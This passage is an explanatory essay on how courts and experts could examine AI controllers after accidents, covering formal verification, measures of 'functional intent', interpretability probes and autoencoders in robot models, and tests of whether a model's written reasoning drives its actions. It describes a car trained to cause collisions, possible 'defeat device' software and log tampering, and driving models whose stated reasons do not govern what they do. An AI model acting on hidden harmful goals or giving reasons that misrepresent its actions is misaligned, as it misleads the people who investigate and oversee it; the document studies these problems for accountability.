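| Pathological | No | Yes |

The reasonable car has no cause to wait if it arrives first. The pathological car waits to lure the other car into the intersection.

The team then trained three cars to match these descriptions, using Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates how much reward each action will bring in each situation. The impatient car received 2,000 points for completing its journey and lost none for a collision. The pathological car received 500 points for a collision and only 50 for completing its journey. The reasonable car, which the paper calls "standard", lost many points for a collision.

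Soid told the three cars apart, but the standard car's answers were "yes, yes" instead of the predicted "yes, no". The second query in the benchmark was broader than its wording. It let both the other car's position and its signal vary, so it covered every situation from the first query. Since the standard car would have stayed put in one of those, the answer to the second query had to be yes as well. An investigator who relied on the wording could have concluded that a reasonable car was lying in wait for victims. The proof was correct, but the formula didn't match the question in the text, so the opposing side's expert should check the formula as well as the answer.

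The times below are averages over ten runs on a workstation with 64 gigabytes of memory, and include both "would" and "might" versions of the counterfactual queries.

| Query | Paths through the program | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Did the car decide to move? | 1 | About 4 seconds |
| What if the signal had been different? | 3 | About 8 seconds |
| The same, with the position of an irrelevant third car specified | 3 | About 17 seconds |
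| What if the signal and the position had been different? | 19 | 139 to 280 seconds |

Allowing a single position to vary multiplied the number of paths by six and the time by roughly 20 to 30. A five-minute wait would be acceptable in a lawsuit, but a camera image contains many thousands of numbers that could vary.

Judson and colleagues do not state the size of the learned models. Basic Q-learning needs no neural network, only a table with one number for each combination of situation and action, and both papers leave support for deep neural networks to future work. So although the crash shows that a few well-chosen questions can separate motives that look alike from outside, it is not evidence that soid could question even NVIDIA's small steering network from 2016.

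Soid has the advantage of analysing the whole program around a learned model. In a second test, a decision tree assessed patients' health risk from body mass index and other data. The program was written for kilograms and metres but received pounds and inches, so it classed a high-risk patient as low-risk. An expert who examined only the tree would have found nothing wrong. Soid took about four seconds to prove that a different weight entry would have changed the classification, which pointed to the faulty input. Robots also constantly convert units and coordinates, where similar mistakes are easy to make.

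The paper on the tool also describes a "defensive" car, trained with different rewards, that did not crash in the same situation. A claimant in a design-defect case could present such a car as a feasible alternative.

### Whether the decision caused the injury

Even if an investigator proves that the delivery robot would have braked for a standing man, a court still needs a test for causation to connect the robot's decision to the broken wrist. Under the simplest test that Judson and colleagues mention, an action causes a harm if the harm would occur whenever the action did and would not occur without it.

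This test fails when a second cause would have produced the same harm without the first. For example, another robot might have been following so closely that it would have hit the man a moment later if the first had stopped. He would still have broken his wrist, so under the simple test the first robot's failure to stop would not count as a cause.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* (2005) offers a more careful definition of "actual causation", meaning what caused a particular event. Their approach describes the situation with variables and with equations for how each variable depends on the others. In a simpler version that Halpern published in 2015, a fact is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

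1. The fact and the outcome both occurred.
2. Changing the fact would have prevented the outcome, provided that we may hold some other variables at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of the fact meets the second condition by itself.

The second robot never touched the man. If we hold that fixed and make the first robot stop, he is unhurt, so the first robot's failure to stop was an actual cause. The second robot's failure to stop was not an actual cause, because changing it makes no difference, whichever other variables we hold fixed.

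A proof about the controller can supply the equation that links what the robot sensed to what it decided. The other equations, which describe braking distances, the man's movements and his injuries, have to come from physics, simulation or witnesses. In the Tempe case, simulations by Uber and Volvo served this purpose, and they relied on assumptions the two companies had built in.

### Inferring intent from behaviour

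Judson and colleagues call the pathological car's purpose "functional intent". They infer it from how the car acts in actual and hypothetical situations, and make no claim about inner experience. They observe that courts cannot replay a human defendant's thoughts either and instead infer purpose from conduct.

In this example, the training code is better evidence of purpose than any of the queries, because it contains the 500-point reward for collisions. A court that obtained this code would hardly need a solver. Functional intent is more useful if the training records are missing, or if a controller learned this behavior without anyone having chosen it. In the second case, it is not obvious that any person intended the crash.

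Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, propose a way of measuring such evidence. They model the robot and its surroundings as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. A program then computes three probabilities of a collision: P under the robot's actual policy, Pmax under the policy most likely to cause one, and Pmin under the policy least likely to. From these they calculate

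intention quotient = (P − Pmin) / (Pmax − Pmin)

scope of agency = Pmax − Pmin

If P is 0.7, Pmax is 0.9 and Pmin is 0.1, the intention quotient is 0.75 and the scope of agency is 0.8. The robot came fairly close to doing everything it could to hit someone, and its choices made a large difference to the outcome. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that uses the same quotient, explains that the assessment has to include agency because a robot's actions are not enough to support a claim of intent when they have little effect on the outcome.

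Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that hit a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The road was slippery, and a parked truck blocked the view. They required a quotient of at least 0.75 for evidence of intent, at most 0.25 for evidence against it, and a scope of agency of at least 0.5 for any conclusion at all. In the crash itself, the quotient was 0.73 but the scope of agency was only 0.18, so no conclusion was possible. The program then added variations in which the road was less slippery, the pedestrian more cautious or the truck absent. With these included, it reached a conclusion about two of three driving policies:

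| Policy | Scenarios analysed | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intent |
| Second | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | No conclusion |
| Third | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intent |

The method could easily classify an error as intentional. The robot by the bins drove straight at a man it could have avoided. A policy designed to hit him would have done the same, so the robot's intention quotient for the accident would be close to 1 and its scope of agency would be high. Yet if its controller responded to him exactly as it responds to bins, few people would say it meant to hit him. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that intent depends on what an agent believes and that their model contains no beliefs, so they claim only that the method provides incomplete evidence of intent.

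Well-chosen variations would help here. If the man had been kneeling a metre to the side, a robot trying to hit him would have swerved towards him, whereas one that mistook him for a bin would have kept its usual distance. The crosswalk study varied the road, the truck and the pedestrian's caution, but it didn't test whether the car would go out of its way to hit someone. That would be the most telling test of "intent", as I understand the ordinary meaning of the word.

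The method also needs a correct model of the surroundings, and someone must first convert the neural controller into a policy for that model. The converted policy is in effect a surrogate, so its fidelity to the controller is again an issue.

### Which inputs guaranteed the decision?

An investigator may also want to know which logged values were enough to determine the decision. An abductive explanation is a set of inputs whose logged values guarantee the output, whatever values the other inputs take. Removing any input from the set would lose the guarantee. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) shows how to find such a set with a solver. The program starts with every input fixed at its logged value. It then frees each input in turn and uses the solver to check whether the output could change. If it could, the program fixes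 that input again; otherwise, the input stays free.

Suppose the two-unit controller braked at a speed of 2 metres per second and a distance of 6 metres. If the speed can vary, h₂ is still 4 and the total is at least 8, so the robot brakes at any speed. If the distance can vary too, the object could be 20 metres away, and the robot might not brake. The distance alone therefore explains the braking. A lawyer can say that the robot braked because the object was 6 metres away, and no opposing expert will find a speed at which that explanation fails.

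The result can depend on the order in which the program frees the inputs, and finding the set with the fewest inputs is harder. Images are a worse problem because the program needs a solver call for every pixel. The guarantee also has to hold even if the free pixels contain meaningless noise, so the explanation may include much of the picture, and the man with the broken wrist would learn nothing from a list of several thousand pixels.

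### How large a network can a solver handle?

Solvers can check neural networks directly, but the difficulty grows quickly with the network's size. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that, for networks made of units like those in the braking controller, it is NP-complete to decide whether any input in a given range produces an output in a given range. As with checking an extracted rule, the known methods can take exponentially long in the worst case.

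Wurm's proof about extracted rules shows why questioning a network is hard by turning a logic puzzle into a network. Each yes-or-no unknown in the puzzle becomes an input between 0 and 1. For each clue, a few units produce a 1 only if the input satisfies that clue, and the network's output reaches 1 only if the input satisfies every clue. A method that could quickly question any network could therefore quickly solve any such puzzle, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

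Real controllers can be easier to check than the worst case. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones. The system used 45 networks, each with 300 hidden units and about 13,000 weights. Each network received five numbers that described the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and scored five pieces of advice, such as "strong left". Reluplex avoids the hopeless task of trying all 2³⁰⁰ on/off patterns. It allows some units to break the "max" rule temporarily, repairs them one by one, and considers a unit's on and off cases separately only if the repairs keep failing. It proved, for example, that within certain distances and speeds the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is approaching from straight ahead. Some proofs took more than a day.

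Since 2020, researchers have compared their tools at an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Many current tools first calculate the range of values that each unit can take. This often shows that a unit is always on or always off for the inputs being checked, so the tool has to consider both cases only for the remaining units. One such tool, α,β-CROWN, runs these calculations on graphics chips and has won the competition several years in a row. In 2022, the benchmarks included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, but the questions covered only very small changes to a picture, which leave most units in the same state. A tool that can answer such questions may fail on a far smaller network if the question covers a wide range of inputs.

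A VLA with 3 to 7 billion parameters is 22 to 51 times as large as VGG-16 and at least 230,000 times as large as an ACAS Xu network. It also contains operations that are harder to analyse than "max", such as multiplying one computed value by another. Current methods are far from able to prove how a VLA would respond to every possible standing man.

To question even a small camera-based controller this way, someone would have to define "a standing man" as a condition on pixels. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, avoided this problem for an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. They trained a second network to generate the camera image for any given position and heading, joined it to the controller, and asked their questions about positions and headings. The proof covers only images that the second network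 can generate, so the parties could still dispute whether those images are realistic.

For a large controller, an expert will usually have to rely on tests. If a robot stops in all of 1,000 altered scenes, and these are a random sample of the relevant ones, its true failure rate is probably below 0.3 percent. This is weaker than a proof, but civil courts decide on likelihood. If a written safety rule limits what the network may do, a solver can examine that rule without analysing the network itself.

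### Can the car lie?

Judson and colleagues write that a formal method is in one sense a better witness than a human, because "while the human can lie, the car cannot". The published version of *‘Put the Car on the Stand’* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2024) keeps this claim. Both versions also state that the method guarantees accurate and comprehensive answers.

The guarantee applies to the program and the logged values that the investigator receives. Judson and colleagues state that they assume both match the real run. If a company changed "person" to "bin" in the log before handing it over, soid would produce valid proofs about an event that never happened. The program could also differ from the one that was running, or contain a "defeat device", like the software that some diesel cars used to detect emissions tests and emit less during them. Judson and colleagues recommend tamper-resistant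 logging and cryptographic checks on the computation. These can show that nobody altered the record, but not that the sensors were right.

Rounding can undermine a proof too. Soid's solver handles numbers as the computer stores them, but many tools for verifying neural networks assume exact arithmetic. Jia and Rinard exploited this difference in 2020 to construct inputs that broke guarantees such tools had supposedly proved.

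A log can accurately record the controller's inputs and still be wrong about the world. In the intersection example, the log contains the entry "RIGHT" for the other car's signal. If the self-driving car had mistaken a reflection for an indicator, the log and every proof based on it would be the same. A proof that starts from the camera image would cover this mistake, but the solver would then have to analyze the network that interprets the image, and that network may be too large for it.

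The same choice arises with the delivery robot. If it is modular and logged the man as a bin, an investigator could probably prove within minutes that the planner would have stopped if the entry had read "person", but this would not explain the detector's mistake.

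## Can the controller's internal activity be read in human concepts?

The detector's mistake arose inside a neural network, and the networks in newer robots are far too large for a solver. Researchers therefore use a less exact method. They record the network's activations, which are the numbers its layers pass on while the robot is working, and search them for features, which are patterns that correspond to something a person can name. An expert examining the robot by the bins would look for a "person" feature and check whether it was active during the approach.

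### Probes and concept directions

A linear probe is a formula that estimates a named fact from the activations at one layer. To build one, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, ran VLAs on recorded situations and averaged the activations at a layer into a single list of numbers x. They also noted the true value of the fact in each situation, such as the position of the gripper. They then fitted weights W and a constant b so that

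estimate = Wᵀx + b

came as close as possible to the true values. Like an artificial neuron, the formula computes a weighted sum. The team tested four VLAs: OpenVLA, an open model, and three models from the company Physical Intelligence. Its probes recovered information about both the robot's state and its actions, and generally estimated the state better.

A probe can also guide a change to the activations. Suppose it estimates a speed of 0.5 metres per second and the permitted maximum is 0.3. The smallest change to x that brings the estimate down to the maximum is

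u = (0.3 − 0.5) W / ‖W‖²

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights. If there are only two weights, 0.3 and 0.4, u is (−0.24, −0.32). The researchers add u to the activations, let the network finish its calculation, and see whether the robot really slows down. With π0.5, one of the Physical Intelligence models, this kept the robot within set limits more often, both in simulation and on a real arm, and the robot could still do its tasks.

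Some concepts, such as "kneeling", have no numerical value to estimate, so in 2018 Been Kim and colleagues at Google proposed defining a concept by examples. An expert collects images that show the concept and images that do not, and finds the direction in the activations that separates the two groups. The expert then calculates whether a small step in that direction would raise or lower a particular output. BaTCAVe, which Ransalu Senanayake's group at Arizona State University developed for robots in 2024, adds a measure of uncertainty to this result. An expert would need that measure when working from few examples, such as only thirty pictures of kneeling people.

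A successful probe shows that the activations contain certain information, but the network may make little use of it. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained probes that identified, with over 99 percent accuracy, which type of instruction a VLA had received. Yet when they told π0.5 not to do a simulated task, it completed the task in 29 of 30 runs.

### Sparse autoencoders

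A probe can find only what someone has thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that sorts activations into features without labels. In the basic version, which *Llama Scope* (2024) describes for a language model, it encodes the activations x as a list of feature strengths f and then decodes them into a reconstruction x̂:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

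ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction. Training adjusts the weights and constants to reduce

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second term favours descriptions that use few features. It is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by λ, a number the researchers choose.

Suppose a layer has two activations, 1.2 and 1.6, and the autoencoder has three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can reconstruct the activations exactly as 1.2 times the first feature plus 1.6 times the second, or as 2 times the third. Training penalises the sum of the strengths, which is 2.8 in the first case and 2 in the second, so it favours the second. If people had labelled the features "object ahead", "object close to the ground" and "kneeling person", the first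 reconstruction would be read as a low object ahead and the second as a kneeling person, a difference that would matter in court. The labels have to come from people because, as *RAVEL* (2024) points out, sparse autoencoders do not produce features with obvious meanings.

Many newer autoencoders drop the penalty and simply keep a fixed number of the strongest features, often 64. To test what a feature does, researchers change its strength while the robot is running. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, use the formula

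x′ = x + (α − 1) fᵢ dᵢ

where fᵢ is the feature's current strength and dᵢ its direction. Setting α to 0 removes the feature, 1 leaves it alone and 2 doubles it. Whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct stays in x.

### Changing what a robot arm does

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) describes the first attempt to steer VLAs through named internal directions, which did not use an autoencoder. The method relies on a VLA usually starting out as a model that produces words. Many of its neurons add a fixed vector to the activations, and a program can calculate which words that vector makes more likely. The team grouped neurons whose words suggested "fast", "slow", "low" or "high" and forced each group to a set value. In ten simulated tasks with OpenVLA, the "fast" groups produced movements on average 28 percent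 larger than those from the "slow" groups.

They also used another VLA, π0-FAST, to control a real UR5 arm. Steering with the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, and steering with the "slow" neurons produced the slowest movements, but the "high" and "fast" neurons gave results similar to no intervention. The speed result is weaker evidence because the arm carried out only the unmodified commands, and the team measured how fast the modified ones would have been. The team had also trained the model on demonstrations that deliberately varied in height and speed, so the steering may have selected among movements that people had already shown the model.

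Researchers often name an autoencoder's features by watching video of the moments when they are active. According to Grant and colleagues, Swann and colleagues (2026) used features of π0.5 to change which object a real arm chose when it had no instruction. Jin and colleagues turned the process around. Their program first finds moments at which the path of the arm changes, and groups them into recurring events such as grasping and releasing. It then ranks features by how sharply they change at these events. The team removed the top features one at a time and compared the success rates with those for randomly chosen features, all in simulation:

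| Part of the model | No change | Top event feature removed | Random feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, image and language part | About 97% | 94% to 96% | About 96% |
| π0.5, movement part | 96.4% | 0% to 15% | 73% to 96% |

The percentages are averages over the top few features, and the ranges cover four layers. In OpenVLA, the event features clearly mattered more than others. In the movement part of π0.5, removing almost any highly active feature made the robot fail. This shows that the robot depends on these features but gives little evidence of what they mean.

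Amplifying features was more informative. Amplifying one feature to one and a half times its normal strength made the simulated arm lift a bowl 6.1 centimetres higher on average, and amplifying another raised the lift by 7.2 centimetres, with no failed tasks. The first feature came from the random comparison group, so the ranking had missed it. On a real robot told to approach either the red or the yellow chips, suppressing selected features moved the arm farther from the chips named in the instruction. Jin and colleagues do not claim reliable control over which colour it approached.

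Grant and colleagues recorded whole sets of a VLA's activations during one task and used them to replace the activations in its last layers while it faced a different scene and instruction. Across 1,968 simulated runs, π0.5 followed the recorded task 99.6 percent of the time. The figure was above 96 percent for two other VLAs, but only 52 and 57 percent for the remaining two. These percentages exclude moments when the movement resembled both tasks about equally, which made up 60 percent of all moments for one model.

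The team repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a real UR10e arm. The arm did the recorded task in all 26 trials in one direction and in 18 of 26 in the other. Random changes of the same size had this effect in only one of 48 trials. When the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position, the arm still reached for the old position in all 50 trials.

Grant and colleagues conclude that the model had learned movements tied to fixed coordinates and had no general concept of the task, which somewhat overstates the result. Without the copied activations, the same arm went to the object's new position. The last two layers of the movement part come just before the output, so copying their activations should send the arm to the old position whatever the earlier layers represent. The experiment is better evidence of where the model stores its target coordinates, which could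 help an investigator determine whether an error arose before or after that point.

### Features with several dimensions

An ordinary autoencoder gives each feature a single strength, but much of what a robot has to represent, such as the position of its gripper, varies in several ways at once. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (October 2026) describes features that are each a small block of numbers, usually three. The whole block is either on or off. Its overall magnitude shows how strongly the feature is present, and the individual numbers show which variant it is. In one VLA, for example, a single block covers words and images of containers, with different kinds of container in different regions of the space its numbers define.

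The team trained both types of features on about 52 million activations from real-robot recordings. It then tried to make MolmoAct2, an open VLA, reach for an object other than the one in its instruction. The table compares each edit with replacing all the activations at the same site. The results are for predicted movements, which no robot carried out.

| What the edited activations represent | Ordinary features: number and effect | Three-number features: number and effect |
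|---|---|---|
| Which object to pick up | 3.5, 82% | 2.2, 84% |
| Where the objects appear | 36, 97% | 20, 85% |
| Where the arm should move | 1, 98% | 1, 100% |

In another 60 trials, the robot attempted the whole task of picking up an object and putting it in a basket. The three-number features redirected it to the other object every time, and it got that object into the basket in 56 trials. Ordinary features redirected it in 53 trials, and it got the object into the basket in 45. The paper doesn't state outright whether a physical robot carried out these trials.

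The same study also traced a behaviour to its training data. One block in π0.5 was active in 56 of 81 recorded moments when a real robot was recovering from a failed grasp, and in none of 25 moments of successful grasping. Using this block, the team found similar recoveries in 6.5 percent of a large set of training recordings. The team then retrained the model so that it did not learn from those moments, which made up about 1.4 percent of the data.

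When someone closed the retrained robot's gripper by hand, the robot took 12.9 seconds to reopen it instead of 3.1 according to the paper's table, or 14.3 instead of 1.9 according to its text. Leaving out similar amounts of data chosen by other methods had much less effect. The retrained robot still completed an ordinary task in all 20 trials. A claimant who blames a robot's training data would want an experiment like this, although the retraining required 32 high-end chips.

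### A hazard that did not make the car brake

The study most clearly relevant to accidents is *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026). It examined Alpamayo-1.5, a driving VLA from NVIDIA that writes out some reasoning and then plans the car's next 6.4 seconds of movement. One member of the research team works at NVIDIA, so the study did not come from a competitor.

In a driving simulator, the researchers built pairs of scenes that differed only in whether a stationary object stood in the car's lane, 8 to 30 metres ahead. With the object there, 58.1 percent of the planned paths ran into it, as did 65 percent at six other simulated locations. Yet a linear probe could detect the object from the activations, and would rank a scene with an object above one without 99.8 percent of the time. At 8 to 12 metres, the planned paths hit the object in every scene. At 8 metres,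 most plans braked almost to a stop, but too late.

Cercola and colleagues distinguish three possible causes of such a failure:

1. The network does not represent the hazard at all.
2. It represents the hazard but cannot produce a safe movement.
3. It represents the hazard and could produce a safe movement, but the hazard has too little influence on the plan.

They call the third a "perception-action binding gap". To measure influence, they keep the car's recent motion e the same and compare the planned movements with and without the hazard:

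Δ(e) = D(q(hazard, e), q(no hazard, e))

Here q gives the probability of each movement the model might plan, and D measures how much two such sets of probabilities differ. In practice, the team used simpler measures, such as the car's planned travel distance.

The probe had largely ruled out the first cause. To test the second, the researchers gave the object's exact position to a small program that nudged each plan towards a safe stop as the model generated it, without changing the model's weights. At the original locations, the share of paths that hit the object fell from 58.1 to 14.5 percent, and all the remaining failures occurred at 8 metres, where there was not enough room to stop. At the other locations, the share fell from 65 to 6 percent. The model could therefore plan a safe stop when the hazard had enough influence on the plan.

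How far the car planned to travel depended far more on its speed than on the hazard. In 120 clips of real driving, removing the record of the car's recent motion changed this distance about ten times as much as blanking out the cameras. The car's written reasoning had even less effect than the cameras. In 273 moments from real drives, the planned distance was correlated with the car's speed (0.65) but not with the distance to an object ahead (0.01). Most of those objects were parked cars that did not require braking, so these recordings show what the plans depended on but not how often the car would crash.

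The car might be able to correct a bad plan a moment later, so the team also let the model replan repeatedly in simulations built from real recordings. When a car ahead stopped, Alpamayo slowed by about 2 metres per second but still hit it in 13 of 24 scenes. With the correcting program, there were no collisions. In a similar test with a stationary car in the lane, gentle braking would have been enough to avoid a collision.

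The study used only simulated hazards. According to Cercola and colleagues, real driving data contain very few cases of a moving car having to brake for a stationary obstacle, because human drivers usually avoid that situation. Standard tests on recorded drives can therefore miss the fault.

The team also tested other driving models. One of them, Senna, chooses among driving decisions expressed in words. It chose to slow down or stop at the same rate, 12 percent, with or without a hazard, although it often mentioned the stopped vehicle. These models differ in too many ways for the comparison to identify a shared cause.

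### Did the machine "know"?

The man with the broken wrist wants to know whether the robot saw him, and a probe could partly answer this. If, at every layer up to the last, the probe can distinguish the scene from one with only bins, the company can hardly claim that the network treated him as just another bin. If it fails at every layer, the first of the three causes becomes more likely, although a better probe might still succeed.

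Even a successful probe would not show that the robot knew it was about to hurt someone. Cercola and colleagues use "perceives" to mean that information can be recovered from the model, and expressly not that the model is aware of it. That information may also be too coarse to identify a danger. The researchers' probe stopped working when they moved it from the first simulator to scenes built from real recordings. After retraining, it could tell a vehicle from an empty road more easily than a stopped vehicle from a moving one. The activations may therefore have represented the presence of a vehicle ahead much more clearly than whether it was in the way.

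The law attributes knowledge to people, so a court would care more about what the company's engineers knew or could have found out. The study would help a claimant here because the team found the gap using pairs of simulated scenes, which any maker of driving software can produce. The team also replaced the object's exact position with an estimate read from the model's activations. This reduced the share of paths that ran into the object at the other locations from 65 to 11.7 percent, and nudging the plan added only 3.8 milliseconds to a 2.3-second planning step. A claimant could present such a program as a feasible safer design. The company could reply that the estimate did not carry over from one kind of image to another, which is a serious weakness for use on real streets.

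### Explaining one accident with features

An expert who says in court that a feature caused an accident should expect several objections. One is that autoencoders do not capture all of a network's activity, and the small remainder can be decisive. At one layer of OpenVLA, Jin and colleagues' autoencoder reconstructed 99.9 percent of the variation in the activations. When they replaced the original activations with the reconstruction, the robot's success rate fell from 68 percent to zero. OpenVLA selects each component of a movement from 256 possible values, so small errors can make it select the wrong value, and these errors can then build up. An expert should therefore report how the robot behaves with the reconstruction in place. In this test, π0.5 had success rates above 95 percent.

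The other side can also challenge the labels. Häon and colleagues counted a neuron's vector as meaningful if at least four of its top 30 words followed a common pattern, and they acknowledge that their groups can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck". *Beyond Task Success* (2026) sorts features automatically, but its program was trained on a sample that people had checked by hand. The manufacturer's expert could label a feature "low object" while the claimant's expert labels it "kneeling person". Both should have to show the images that activate the feature most strongly, along with images of kneeling people that do not activate it.

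A deeper problem is that different sets of features can fit the same activations. The October study provides direct evidence, since several ordinary features often covered what a single block represented, and both types could redirect the arm. In research on language models, Leask and colleagues similarly concluded that sparse autoencoders "do not find canonical units of analysis" (cited in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, 2025), which means there may be no single correct list of features to discover.

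Disagreement between accounts of the controller's internal activity matters less if they agree on what the robot would have done. A court that wants to know whether the robot would have stopped for a standing man doesn't need to decide whether the network represents him with one block or three separate features. If the accounts disagree about whether the robot would have stopped, the court has to choose between them, and an expert can test both predictions by running the controller.

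A feature that matters over many runs may have played no part in a particular accident. Jin and colleagues discard any event that occurs in fewer than half of the runs of a task, which is sensible for studying normal behaviour but would remove most accidents. Grant and colleagues found that removing a single feature made no difference in 28 to 92 percent of the combinations of concept and task they tested, probably because several features carry the same information. To explain one collision, an expert has to start from the robot's recorded approach to it and change the feature there.

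The best reply to all these objections is that researchers can alter a feature and see whether the robot's behavior changes. A feature that is active whenever the robot brakes may accompany braking without contributing to it. If removing the feature from an otherwise identical replay stops the robot from braking, it contributed to the braking, whatever label researchers give it. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats an autoencoder's features as hypotheses that researchers have to test in controlled experiments.

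An intervention can still mislead, because it may push the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. This may partly explain why π0.5 collapsed when almost any important feature was removed. A careful expert would therefore make small changes as well as large ones, and compare each with random changes of the same size.

For the robot by the bins, the expert could replay the approach and gradually strengthen the feature for "person". If the robot then stops, and random changes do not have the same effect, the network was able to stop for a person but did not represent this one strongly enough. More training images of people kneeling might have helped. If the feature was already strong when the robot kept going, the fault probably lies between perception and movement, and more of those images might not have prevented the injury to the man's wrist.

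## Are a robot's stated reasons the causes of its actions?

Some robots write out reasons in ordinary words before or while they move. These reasons are easier to read than features, which require an expert, a working replay and much argument about labels. Suppose the log of the robot by the bins contains the sentence "Bins on the right, path ahead clear, continue at current speed." A lawyer could read that to a jury, and it would sound like testimony, but it explains the accident only if it influenced the robot's movement.

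### How the text comes about

A VLA writes its reasons as other language models write text. It adds one word or piece of a word at a time, according to how likely each is to follow the images, the instruction and the words so far. Training determines these likelihoods. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which developers first train the model on demonstrations that come with written reasons and then reward it for good movements. The reward shapes the text only indirectly.

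Engineers can connect the text to the movement in two ways. Let x be everything the robot receives, c the text and a the movement. If the reasoning feeds the action, the robot draws

c from p(c | x), then a from p(a | c, x)

If it produces them in parallel, it draws

c from p(c | x), and a from p(a | x)

Text and movement usually agree even in the parallel design, because both depend on the same images. A car approaching a red light will tend to output the text "red light" and to brake, although neither causes the other. The driving model OmniDrive's planner does not receive the reasoning, so Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) left the model out of their experiments in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*.

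Even when the robot's stated reasoning is passed to the part that computes the movement, that part also receives the images and may have learned to ignore the text. A diagram of the software can therefore show that the reasoning could not have influenced the movement, but confirming that it did requires an experiment.

Sometimes there are no written reasons to examine. Tang and colleagues describe systems that learn from written reasons in training but do not produce them while driving, and others that write them only in difficult scenes.

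### Swapping the reasons

The most direct experiment replaces the text and leaves everything else alone:

1. An expert runs the robot on a recorded scene and saves its text and its planned path.
2. The expert feeds the same text back in. If the path changes, the editing procedure is interfering with the result.
3. The expert feeds in a rewording with the same meaning, because a network may react to any change in wording.
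4. The expert feeds in text with a different meaning, keeping the images, the motion history and the random numbers the same.

The effect of the meaning is then

D(path with new meaning, original path) − D(path with rewording, original path)

where D is the average distance between two paths. If the rewording shifts the path by 10 centimetres and the new meaning shifts it by 35, the meaning accounts for 25.

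In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated robot arm and added a contradictory instruction. The arm's model, DeepThinkVLA, writes a few sentences of reasoning before every ten movement steps. The researchers swapped object names in either the instruction or the reasoning, so that "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". Each row of the table covers 600 attempts at ten tasks.

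| Instruction | Reasoning | Success at the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The robot's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | The robot's own, with object names swapped | 76.5% |
| Swapped | The robot's own, based on the swapped instruction | 11.5% |
| Swapped | What the robot writes for the correct instruction | 59.3% |

In the last two rows the robot received the same wrong instruction, so the rise from 11.5 to 59.3 percent must come from the text. All ten tasks took place in one scene, and the robot could not tell from the images alone which task to do. In three other sets of tasks, where the images revealed more about what to do, swapping names in the reasoning lowered success by only 3 to 6 points. Trinh and colleagues had also predicted that correct reasoning would bring success to within 15 points of normal, but it remained 38 points below normal.

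*When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) summarises these tests as showing that the movements respond to object names but not to spatial terms or the order of the steps. If the delivery robot behaved similarly, the word "bins" might have affected its path while "on the right" had no effect.

### The same experiment with cars

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study from Uber, tested three driving models in a simulator. With one of them, ORION, the car sped up, slowed down or kept its speed as the model's text implied in 74 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the situation, but a further test showed that the text was not influencing the car through its meaning. The researchers took a text that had accompanied braking and inserted it throughout a drive on an empty road. It shortened the planned path in 81.9 percent of steps, by 44 centimetres on average. The same words in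 random order had almost exactly the same effect, and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened the path by 85 centimetres.

Alpamayo-1.5, the NVIDIA model that often failed to brake for an obstacle its activations represented, gave the opposite result. On an empty road, text about a pedestrian shortened its planned path over the next two seconds by 35 centimetres, and text about a car shortened it by 39. Text telling it to speed up lengthened the path by 8 centimetres. These differences add up as the car drives, and after 5.9 seconds with the text about a car, it was 20 metres behind where it would have been without that text. On another route, the model reported speed bumps and animals that weren't there, and the car got stuck in all four trials. With the text about speeding up, it finished every time.

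Manalu and colleagues ran similar tests on recordings of real driving: 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV. The table shows how far the planned path shifted on average, in centimetres. The three text columns exclude the effect of rewording alone.

| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Decision taken from another scene | Decision rewritten to differ | Cameras blanked |
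|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 45 | 1 | 20 | 237 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 67 | 11 | 26 | 258 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 18 | 2 | −2 | 241 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 22 | 7 | 48 | 324 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.5 | 48 | 64 | 328 |

AutoVLA and ORION react more to missing text than to wrong text, which agrees with the Uber study's result for ORION. Alpamayo-1.5 responds to the text's meaning, but even rewriting its decision moved its path only a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did.

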